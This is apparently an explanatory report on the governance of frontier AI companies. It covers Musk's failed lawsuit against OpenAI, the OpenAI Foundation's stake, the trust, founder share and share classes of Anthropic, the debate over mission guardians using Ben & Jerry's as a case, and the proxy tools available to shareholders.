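Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had accepted his money for a charity and then used it to enrich themselves. By the time of the trial, which began in Oakland in April 2026, two main claims were left:

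- **Breach of charitable trust:** OpenAI had used donations for purposes other than the charitable one Musk gave them for.
- **Unjust enrichment:** the defendants had unfairly profited from his donations.

Musk also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. He asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations came with no conditions, and that Musk was trying to sabotage a competitor of his own AI company. Nadella testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

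On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, The Free Press Journal reports. Because Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, the first claim had to have arisen no earlier than August 2021 and the second no earlier than August 2022. By August 2021, OpenAI had publicly operated a for-profit arm, with Microsoft as an investor, for at least two years. Musk said he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023, but the jury did not accept this.

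The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The claim that Microsoft had helped with a breach of trust also failed, because Musk could no longer sue over the breach itself.

Jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form that The Decoder (2026) published. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that they also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff. The result therefore did not establish that a charity may lawfully turn its research into a business in this way.

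Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision a technicality. He will probably find it hard to win, because when a donor should have noticed a problem is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot". Even a successful appeal would most likely lead only to another trial.

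For now, the attorneys general are the most important outside check on whether OpenAI keeps to its charitable purpose. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, six months before signing the memorandum.

### The Foundation's $167 billion and a possible listing

The Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or about 0.025% of its holdings. However, it had received the stake only two months before the year ended and could not easily sell unlisted shares.

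So much wealth in one company creates a conflict of interest even for directors who own no shares themselves. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion, more than 340 times what it gave away in 2025. A director who thought of the medical research that $14 billion could pay for might hesitate to halt the release. The Foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling its ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would still appoint the board, because that power comes from its Class N shares.

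A stock market listing would make such sales much easier. *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially a week after Anthropic. The filing also came soon after Musk's defeat had removed the risk that a court would undo the company's structure. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and OpenAI has not announced a date since.

A listing would not by itself weaken the Foundation's control, since new investors could buy shares that carry no right to vote for directors. A listing would make it far easier for shareholders to sue over how the board balances profit against the public benefit, because they need to own much less stock to sue a listed PBC. Employees could sell their shares on any trading day, so a boardroom crisis could no longer cancel a sale they were counting on, as one nearly did in 2023. A crisis could still make the share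 price collapse before they sold.

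## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and an employee vote

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI, people whom investors did not choose elect most of the directors. OpenAI gives this power to a foundation with a large stake in the company, while Anthropic gives it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no part of the company. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, the founders, through a single share, decide who fills the other three seats, and employees vote on a few matters. The outcome of a serious dispute would depend on which of these groups sided with each other.

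### How the trust works

In 2021, Anthropic wrote a Long-Term Benefit Committee into its investment documents, then had lawyers look for weaknesses in it. In 2023, it replaced the committee with a trust that holds Class T stock, a special class whose holder can elect and remove a set number of directors.

Most trusts hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The LTBT is instead a purpose trust, which under Delaware law pursues an aim. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly strikes the balance required of a public benefit corporation. They therefore can't simply ignore investors, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore them in safety decisions. According to Morley and colleagues, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, but the public can't.

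The trust has five positions, each with a one-year term. The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner adds that they do this by majority vote, must tell the board's nominating committee in advance, and can renew each other's terms indefinitely. Letting trustees choose their successors stops founders and investors from filling the trust with their allies, but it also means that hardly anyone can replace trustees who become careless or too friendly with management, a weakness that OpenAI's old board shared.

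The trust's share of board seats grew as time passed and Anthropic raised money, and the company promised it a majority within four years. Anthropic reasoned that young companies work best with few people to consult, and that a gradual start would leave time to correct mistakes.

### When the trust gained its majority

According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. It had four directors in office by April, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board. Jay Kreps, a software executive also chosen by the trust, resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders.

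The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found Kreps's seat still empty in early October. The trust's directors had therefore held a majority for about five weeks in the spring. For more than four months afterwards, Dario Amodei could decide most tied votes, because the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic had formally kept its promise, and the trustees could have restored the majority by appointing another director.

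The trust has also had vacancies. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five trustees. Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee in January 2026, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. Those four were Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth position was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

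Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and none of the present four made a career in AI safety. Trustees mainly have to judge people, so this would matter less if their directors had safety expertise. But KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names only two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The board may therefore depend heavily on Amodei's knowledge when it checks his decisions.

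### Five classes of stock

Anthropic rewrote its charter for its IPO. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September 2026 that the company was asking shareholders to approve stock with extra votes for the founders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Amodei's stake at about 2%, so with one vote per share the founders could have lost every board seat that the trust doesn't fill. Anthropic justified the new stock by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

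The listed company has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | Conversion or end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Does not convert |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
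| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes four directors; no general vote | None | No expiry date |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | A holder who joins a competitor loses it |

The founders can have 50.1% of the votes while the trust chooses most of the board because the directors come from two separate elections. The general vote elects three directors and decides most other proposals. The founders' share and the Class A shares count in that vote, but the trust's share doesn't. Only the trust's share counts in the election of the other four directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the two powers together as if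 they were percentages of one vote.

The founders' share gains votes as Anthropic issues Class A stock, so the founders keep 50.1% of the total vote however much stock the company sells. If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' share carries about 10.04 billion. That rises to about 15.06 billion if Anthropic then issues another 5 billion Class A shares.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah own the company that holds the founders' share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it. If no four agree, the share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. A proposal backed by 60% of Class A votes would then get 60% of the total, so ordinary shareholders would in effect decide.

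Each remaining founder gains power as others leave. Once only three are left, two people can direct a majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that founders can donate 98% of their shares and still keep a say over the controlling vote. Dario Amodei also has the permanent right to vote the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

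When too few founders remain, their share disappears and Class A shareholders have the whole general vote, which would still elect only three of the seven directors. Anthropic would also divide the board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could need several annual elections to win even those three seats. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the founders' share is gone.

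### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment, and admitted in 2023 that such designs rarely work perfectly at the first attempt. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust's power grew. Reports put it at 75% of the votes on one route until November 2025, and later at 85%. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still said a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Some scholars consider this "kill switch" a strength of the design.

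The founders' share means that all the Class A shares together now have only 49.9% of the general vote. Outside investors acting alone have therefore lost any power over the trust that depends on a majority of general votes. An 85% majority would require the founders' support and 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points, or about 70% of Class A votes.

Mowshowitz reads the October registration statement as now allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. The employees vote through their Class E stock. The old provision protected people who had invested in an experiment, whereas the new one depends on people who work at the company and have probably thought harder about its mission than most investors.

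Employees are not fully independent, though. The founders run the company that pays and promotes them, and employees who own shares lose money when a delay lowers the share price. A researcher who leaves for a rival because Anthropic has become reckless also loses the vote, which leaves the decision to colleagues who are content to stay.

The trust's control of its own seats is also limited because, as Zinner notes, one of the four directors it elects needs an additional approval. The nominating committee and employees take part in reviewing the trust's choice for that seat, which could stop the trustees from appointing someone unqualified. But Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement that such a committee be independent, and the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on it. She can therefore help review a director who is supposed to be a check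 on the founders.

The trust needs this seat for a majority on the board. If the seat stays empty, the trust has three directors and the general vote has elected three.

### If the trust wants a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees conclude that Dario Amodei is playing down a serious danger and should go. The dispute might develop as follows:

1. The trustees take their concern to the directors they elected. They cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, because the filing denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy.
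2. If all four of those directors agree, they can outvote the other three and dismiss him. But they owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and must make up their own minds. The trust can't order them to vote a particular way.
3. If some of them refuse, the trust can remove them and elect others. A new director for the reviewed seat needs the additional approval, which may be hard to get once the purpose is obvious.
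4. If that seat stays empty and the other three directors support Amodei, the vote is tied and he keeps his job. If he abstains because the vote concerns him, three votes to two are enough to remove him.
5. If he loses his job, the founders can still use their share to keep him on the board. They can also ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

The last step resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023, except that Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign. To avoid the mistakes of OpenAI's directors, the trustees would need a credible successor and a clear explanation for the staff from the first day. That explanation may be difficult to give if the evidence against the chief executive is confidential or too dangerous to publish.

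### If the founders want to end the trust

Suppose the trust's directors repeatedly delay new models, and the founders decide that the trust itself is the problem. Winning the general vote wouldn't help them, because only the trust can remove the directors it elected.

The charter gave the trust strong protection even before the listing. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* concluded that Class T stock would last until the trust agreed to convert it, and that Anthropic could not remove its powers before then. Loops found a similar rule in the September 2026 charter, which required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes for conversion.

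The founders could try to persuade the trustees to accept weaker powers. If that failed, at least four of the seven founders would have to agree to use their share against the trust, and then persuade the employees to support them. The trust's survival would depend mostly on the staff, who might support the delays because they joined a company willing to make them, or might blame them for the fall in the value of their shares.

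If the founders succeeded and the trust's four seats passed to the general vote, the founders' share of the vote would be enough to elect the entire board. Anthropic would then resemble Meta, except that seven founders would together hold the control that Mark Zuckerberg holds there. KSL reports that Anthropic has planned for Class T stock disappearing or passing to someone not bound by the mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. But public benefit corporation law leaves them so much discretion that a board chosen by the founders could probably justify most of what the founders wanted.

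### If outside shareholders want faster growth

Outside shareholders have the weakest position. Suppose a long delay in training the next model lowers the share price, and several large funds nominate three directors who promise quicker releases. The founders' share would defeat the nominees even if every Class A shareholder voted for them.

The funds could win only if the founders were divided. If four founders could not agree and 70% of Class A votes went to the funds' three candidates, the founders' share would split in the same proportion and all three would be elected. The four directors from the trust would still outnumber them.

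*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) predicts that the listing will put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Shareholders can sell their shares, and the share price is the most likely way for that pressure to reach the board. Anthropic can resist it for a while. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 30, 2026. But those commitments continue for many years, so if the company grew too slowly, it would eventually have to borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate.

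A lower price would also hurt the people who are supposed to resist the pressure it creates. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. After giving away 80%, a founder would still have about $4 billion. Many employees also have much of their wealth in the company. The trustees own no shares, so they can wait more calmly than anyone else involved for the price to recover.

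### Is the trust's power real?

Before the listing, critics doubted that the trust had any real power. A 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details, so it had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The post also warned that people could accidentally write a weak trust agreement, and that OpenAI had shown how far real power in an AI company can differ from what is set out in its governing documents.

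Anthropic replied, in effect, that an untested design needs an override for emergencies. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how easily shareholders could have used the override. An 85% threshold is very hard to reach if hundreds of independent investors hold the votes, but fairly easy if the founders and a few large investors hold nearly all of them. Outsiders could not tell which was closer to the truth without knowing who held the votes and exactly how the agreement counted them.

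Because Anthropic's charter protected Class T stock so firmly, loops reasoned that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Loops also found signs of a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust could elect, and urged Anthropic to publish both agreements.

On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque. It also said the trust could stop company decisions, which is true mainly in an indirect sense. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic had to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trustees could then try to prevent those actions through the directors they had elected.

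Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its registration statement. The complaint about secrecy is therefore much weaker now, although Anthropic could have answered its critics better by publishing the trust agreement in 2023.

The filing also shows that "powerless" was too strong, because the trust has a legal right to elect and remove most of the board, its stock has no expiry date, and outside investors can't outvote the founders to get rid of it. The critics were right that other people could overrule the trust, and those people are now the founders and employees. The trust therefore protects better against impatient investors than against founders who have lost their caution but kept their staff's loyalty.

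No document can show how the trustees would behave in a real conflict. The best evidence so far is their delay in filling the seat that Kreps left. Amodei had the casting vote on most questions while it was empty, so if the trustees had seen themselves as a check on him, they would have had a strong reason to fill it quickly. They may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, or they may not have expected to need the majority.

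## Should anyone be able to override investors?

OpenAI and Anthropic both have mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who can put the company's mission above investors' returns. On the day Anthropic listed, Stokel-Walker asked who gets to say no when safety and profit conflict. At most companies, it is the directors whom investors elect. Some critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, while others worry that they will do too much.

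### The case for guardians

The argument for overriding investors begins with the claim that markets underprice catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they may profit from a launch that does far greater harm to everyone else. Shareholders who care about others don't necessarily prevent this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies to AI a 2017 theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who imagine a bidder offering a high price for a "clean" company in order to make it "dirty" and more profitable.

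Suppose the bid would earn one shareholder $1,000, and that shareholder would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm. If their shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing the bid is worth half a cent to them, so they sell. The other shareholders do the same. Directors who expect this themselves make the company dirty to keep control. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift".

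Regulators could in theory prevent the harm, but they are slow. California's AI safety law took effect more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. Hart and Zingales add that some harms are cheapest to prevent inside the company. For example, not burning coal costs less than removing the pollution from the air afterwards. A dangerous model may be an extreme case, since nobody can recall it once copies have spread.

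Some argue that if neither investors nor regulators will stop a dangerous launch, someone who doesn't profit from it should hold a veto. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a guardian without shares has no financial reason to be reckless but also none to be diligent or well informed. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that a company can reward managers for profit, but that benefit to society is too open-ended a goal for it to reward guardians in the same way.

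The case also assumes that stopping one company does some good. Fried and Reiter doubt it, because rivals without guardians will rush to pursue whatever a guarded company gives up. A delay could still help if the company is well ahead of its rivals, or if it persuades them or a government to act.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission may conflict sharply with those investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and an ice cream maker.

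Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. The consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000 for about $326 million. Under the deal's unusual terms, nine of the 11 directors would choose their own colleagues and successors, and Unilever could not remove them. These nine had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

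The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a Vermont factory. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territory was inconsistent with its values, and that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022.

Unilever had objected to the decision. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel altogether. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a line to the announcement promising that the company would stay in Israel.

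At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's main fund held $111 million of them, and *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the states' total at almost $1 billion. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, and between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. The activist investor Nelson Peltz urged the chief executive to end the boycott and later joined the board.

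In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit from the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic brand names. The independent directors sued. They won two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups and a promise to spend $2 million a year on Palestinian almonds, but didn't get the sale reversed. They sued again in 2024, claiming Unilever had broken the settlement.

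Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, removing the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

### Double trouble

Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also achieved the opposite of what they thought their mission required. The guardians wanted the ice cream out of Israel, but Zinger can now sell it there indefinitely.

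Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The dismissal nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, but Altman returned and most of the directors left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Gioino notes that neither gave their new company guardians.

Directors whom investors can replace will usually back down when a fight becomes too expensive. Self-appointed guardians don't have to back down, and nobody pays them more for judging well. Fried and Reiter therefore think such guardians can do too much as well as too little.

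Some companies controlled by a charity or foundation do well for their investors, but Fried and Reiter don't find this reassuring. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate company, and uses its income to run a school. The foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk pays for medical research. The trust and the foundation both need their companies to make money, so they rarely have a serious conflict with other investors. Bosch and Patagonia have mission-minded controllers but no outside investors who could be harmed.

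Their preferred safeguard is a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians. They expected Anthropic's version to work mostly as a deterrent. Jesse Fried told Gioino that guardians could push the company in a direction but "can't go too far".

OpenAI's investors have a much weaker power. Holders of two-thirds of the shares outside the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any year, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Fried and Reiter don't expect the current guardians to repeat the events of 2023. They worry more about unknown successors decades from now, since nobody in 2000 foresaw what Ben & Jerry's board would do in 2021. In a short summary of the paper, Fried and Reiter predict that any future company with guardians will install a kill switch.

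### How much three companies can prove

Some of the damage to Unilever probably had other causes. The company published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, when rising commodity prices were reducing its margins. It was worth about $150 billion, so pension funds' sales of less than $1 billion can hardly explain a $10 billion fall. Fried discloses having served as an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes.

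Three companies are a very small sample. Even if only a fifth of companies with guardians ended in disaster, there would be about a 10% chance that at least two of the first three would. Ben & Jerry's also had about 20 quiet years before its disaster.

The evidence that guardians defeat their own mission could also be explained by their lack of power. Unilever, not the board, gave Zinger permanent rights, and employees and Microsoft forced OpenAI's directors to give in. In both cases the guardians started a fight with a stronger party and lost. Fried and Reiter concede that Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. That is as much a reason to give guardians better powers as to make them easier to remove.

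The stakes are also much higher in decisions about catastrophic risk than in an ice-cream brand's political decisions about where to sell. Blocking the early launch in the earlier example would leave society $51 billion better off, because the expected harm is about twice the $50 billion profit. Blocking a harmless launch with the same profit would waste $50 billion. Guardians would therefore do more good than harm as long as about half of the launches they blocked were truly dangerous, even if they upset investors every time.

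### Guardians that investors can remove

The kill switch may undermine guardians in the situations they exist to handle. Fried and Reiter argue that investors wouldn't use it when humanity was at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. But the evidence would rarely be clear enough for everyone to agree that the risk was real. Guardians are most useful when investors doubt a danger that the guardians take seriously, or when investors accept the danger but expect to profit anyway. In both cases investors have a reason to remove the guardians, and guardians who know this may give way before anybody votes.

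At Anthropic, the power to overrule the trust has also shifted since Fried and Reiter wrote. They expected the founders' stakes to shrink as the company sold more shares, making it harder for the founders to protect the trust from other investors. Instead the founders gave themselves a share that outvotes outside investors, and Mowshowitz thinks they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Outside investors who buy Anthropic's shares therefore can't remove guardians who hurt them, and Fried and Reiter's main reason for thinking Anthropic safer for investors than OpenAI is now much weaker.

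### The people paid in shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, April 2025) gives a different explanation of why guardians fail. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against shareholders when the greater danger came from "superstakeholders", the employees and business partners who own a stake in future profits and supply something the company can't do without.

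Employees at an ordinary company have reason to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit, because it can lead to pay cuts or layoffs. AI researchers are so scarce that they face little risk of either, and they can gain a lot from higher profits. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so an early employee's stake could have nearly tripled in value.

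Microsoft had similar power over OpenAI. Much of its investment was reportedly cloud computing credit, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Large partners also want to protect their own share prices. Samsung lost more than $120 billion in market value amid fears that it was falling behind in AI.

*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI could strip its investors of every vote and still drift towards profit, because its staff can leave and its supplier can turn off the computers. On this view, becoming a public benefit corporation wouldn't help, since that changes what directors may consider but not what researchers and suppliers can do. *Amoral Drift* also finds a gap in how Anthropic's trust is enforced, because shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but have little reason to sue trustees who let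 it do something unsafe and profitable.

The article states that it can only speculate about what happened inside OpenAI in 2023. Employees' shares gave them a motive for wanting Altman back, but nobody has shown that it was the main one. They may have had other reasons, such as loyalty.

### Which remedy follows

Fried and Reiter want people with money at stake to be able to restrain guardians, which leads to either a kill switch or having no guardians. According to *Amoral Drift*, such people already restrain guardians too much. That view leads to changes in how a developer pays and depends on people. For example, it could pay researchers more in cash, make them wait longer before selling shares, and buy computing from several suppliers.

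Start-ups pay staff in shares because they have little cash and banks won't lend them much. That reason is weaker for Anthropic, which had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. But if it stopped offering shares while its rivals continued, it would probably lose researchers to them.

The two remedies conflict over who should hold Anthropic's kill switch. Fried and Reiter designed their argument around outside investors. If *Amoral Drift* is right, the founders and employees who now hold the switch are about the worst people to have it, because they both own large shareholdings and have skills the company needs.

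Both diagnoses fit what happened at OpenAI, where the directors had the power to start a crisis but couldn't prevail in it. This suggests giving guardians narrower powers that they can use without causing one, such as the OpenAI safety committee's power to halt a single release.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

Even guardians who behave well have unusual power for people nobody elected. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". Ben & Jerry's articles described a "progressive, nonpartisan" mission centred on families, the environment and small farms, and Fried and Reiter argue that its directors went well beyond this by taking a side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity leaves far more room for interpretation. One guardian could sincerely think it required a pause, while another could think it required releasing a medical model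 as soon as possible.

Judges and central bankers also hold power without winning elections, but they usually have to explain their decisions in public, and legislators can change their powers. Guardians could accept similar limits by publishing their reasons and letting an outside body choose some of their successors. OpenAI's guardians answer in part to two state attorneys general, although Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita has argued that such officials are usually too busy and understaffed to supervise nonprofits properly.

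Tallarita concluded from Altman's dismissal that a company serious about a social purpose has to restrain its executives as well as its investors, but that nobody had yet designed a structure that reliably prevents amoral drift, as Board Agenda reported in December 2023. Tallarita also argued that even independent directors need a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. He thought the best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable and so "strike an alliance with the profit motive".

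Tallarita also wanted directors with more "cognitive distance", meaning they see AI's risks differently from the people who build it. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts for this, and its replacement may have had too many conventional business people. This advice is in tension with proposals to fill safety committees with AI specialists, who understand the evidence better but may share the developers' assumptions.

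In November 2026 Tallarita returned to the subject in a podcast about Anthropic's filing. *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) describes a discussion of the company's disinterested trustees, its unequal share classes and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. An alliance with the profit motive can't help then, because somebody has to be willing to lose money. This is partly why Tallarita's 2023 article concluded that governments must take responsibility for catastrophic risks.

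### Founders, public seats and regulators

Other people could hold the power to stop a launch:

| Who can stop a launch | Who can replace them | Do they profit from the launch? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardians with a kill switch | A large majority of shareholders | Not personally |
| Guardians without one | Mostly the guardians themselves | Not personally |
| A founder with most of the votes | Nobody | Yes, often by billions of dollars |
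| A director named by the government | The government | Usually not |
| A regulator | The government | No |

Founder control is the quickest way to protect a mission, and Hart and Zingales list extra votes for founders as one remedy for drift. A determined founder can refuse any takeover and ignore a falling share price. But the protection lasts only as long as the founder stays committed. Cohen and Greenfield controlled Ben & Jerry's through shares with extra votes, and Unilever still bought the company.

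A government could take a seat on the board or a special share with a veto. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president name one director and block certain changes, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of dangerous models. The veto would be more useful than the seat, because a director named by the government would still owe duties to the company and its shareholders.

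Voters could at least replace politicians who misused a veto over investors. But a government may press for speed because it wants a powerful model for its armed forces or wants to stay ahead of other countries. Seats for ordinary members of the public would avoid some of this, but somebody would have to choose them, and they would depend heavily on the company to explain the technology.

Unlike any arrangement inside a single company, regulation binds every developer in a country at once, so a company that obeys a rule doesn't lose customers to a domestic rival that ignores it. Fried and Reiter accept that governments struggle to regulate such a fast-moving technology, but they warn regulators not to rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily.

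A law could also combine the two by requiring every frontier developer to have a guardian with a narrow safety veto. A public body would appoint the guardian and could dismiss them, so the guardian would not answer to investors or staff. The guardian would see confidential test results and could act within days. The main risk is that a careless or politically motivated public body could appoint bad guardians at every developer at once.

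## What shareholders can do

Investors who think a frontier developer is being reckless have five main tools. They can elect different directors, put proposals to a vote, inspect the company's records, sue on its behalf or sell their shares. None of these lets outside investors block a particular model, and Microsoft is the only leading developer where they could replace the whole board. Since 2025, regulators and state legislatures have made several of these tools harder to use.

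### Electing directors

Electing directors is the only tool that changes who makes the decisions. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund, won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board although it owned about 0.02% of the company. It succeeded because the largest index fund managers backed some of its candidates. An investor worried about AI could try the same at Microsoft, but would have to convince those managers that a more cautious Microsoft would be worth more.

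At Alphabet, a campaign like that would need the support of Larry Page or Sergey Brin. Their votes also make it harder to see how unpopular a director is with other shareholders. At the annual meeting in June 2026, John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, won 85% of the votes. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), he would have had about 54% without the ten-vote Class B shares, which belong mostly to insiders. Without those shares, he would have been expected to offer his resignation if his support had been about four points lower.

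### Proposals about AI

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor puts on the company's ballot, usually to ask the board for a report or a new policy. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, someone who has owned $2,000 of shares for three years can file one, and the company must include it on the ballot unless an exception applies. Most proposals are only requests, so a board can legally ignore even one that wins a majority.

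None of the proposals below did. The estimates in the last column leave out Alphabet's Class B shares and, at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

| Meeting | Who filed | Request | Votes in favour | Estimate without those votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 21% | – |
| Apple, February 2024 | AFL-CIO, a trade union federation | Report on how Apple uses AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | – |
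| Microsoft, December 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) | Report on the sources of AI training data | About 36% | – |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | NLPC | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | SHARE, for a Canadian church pension plan | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11% |
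| Alphabet, June 2026 | Inspire Investing | Report on AI and water use | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta, 2026 | NLPC | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | 30% |

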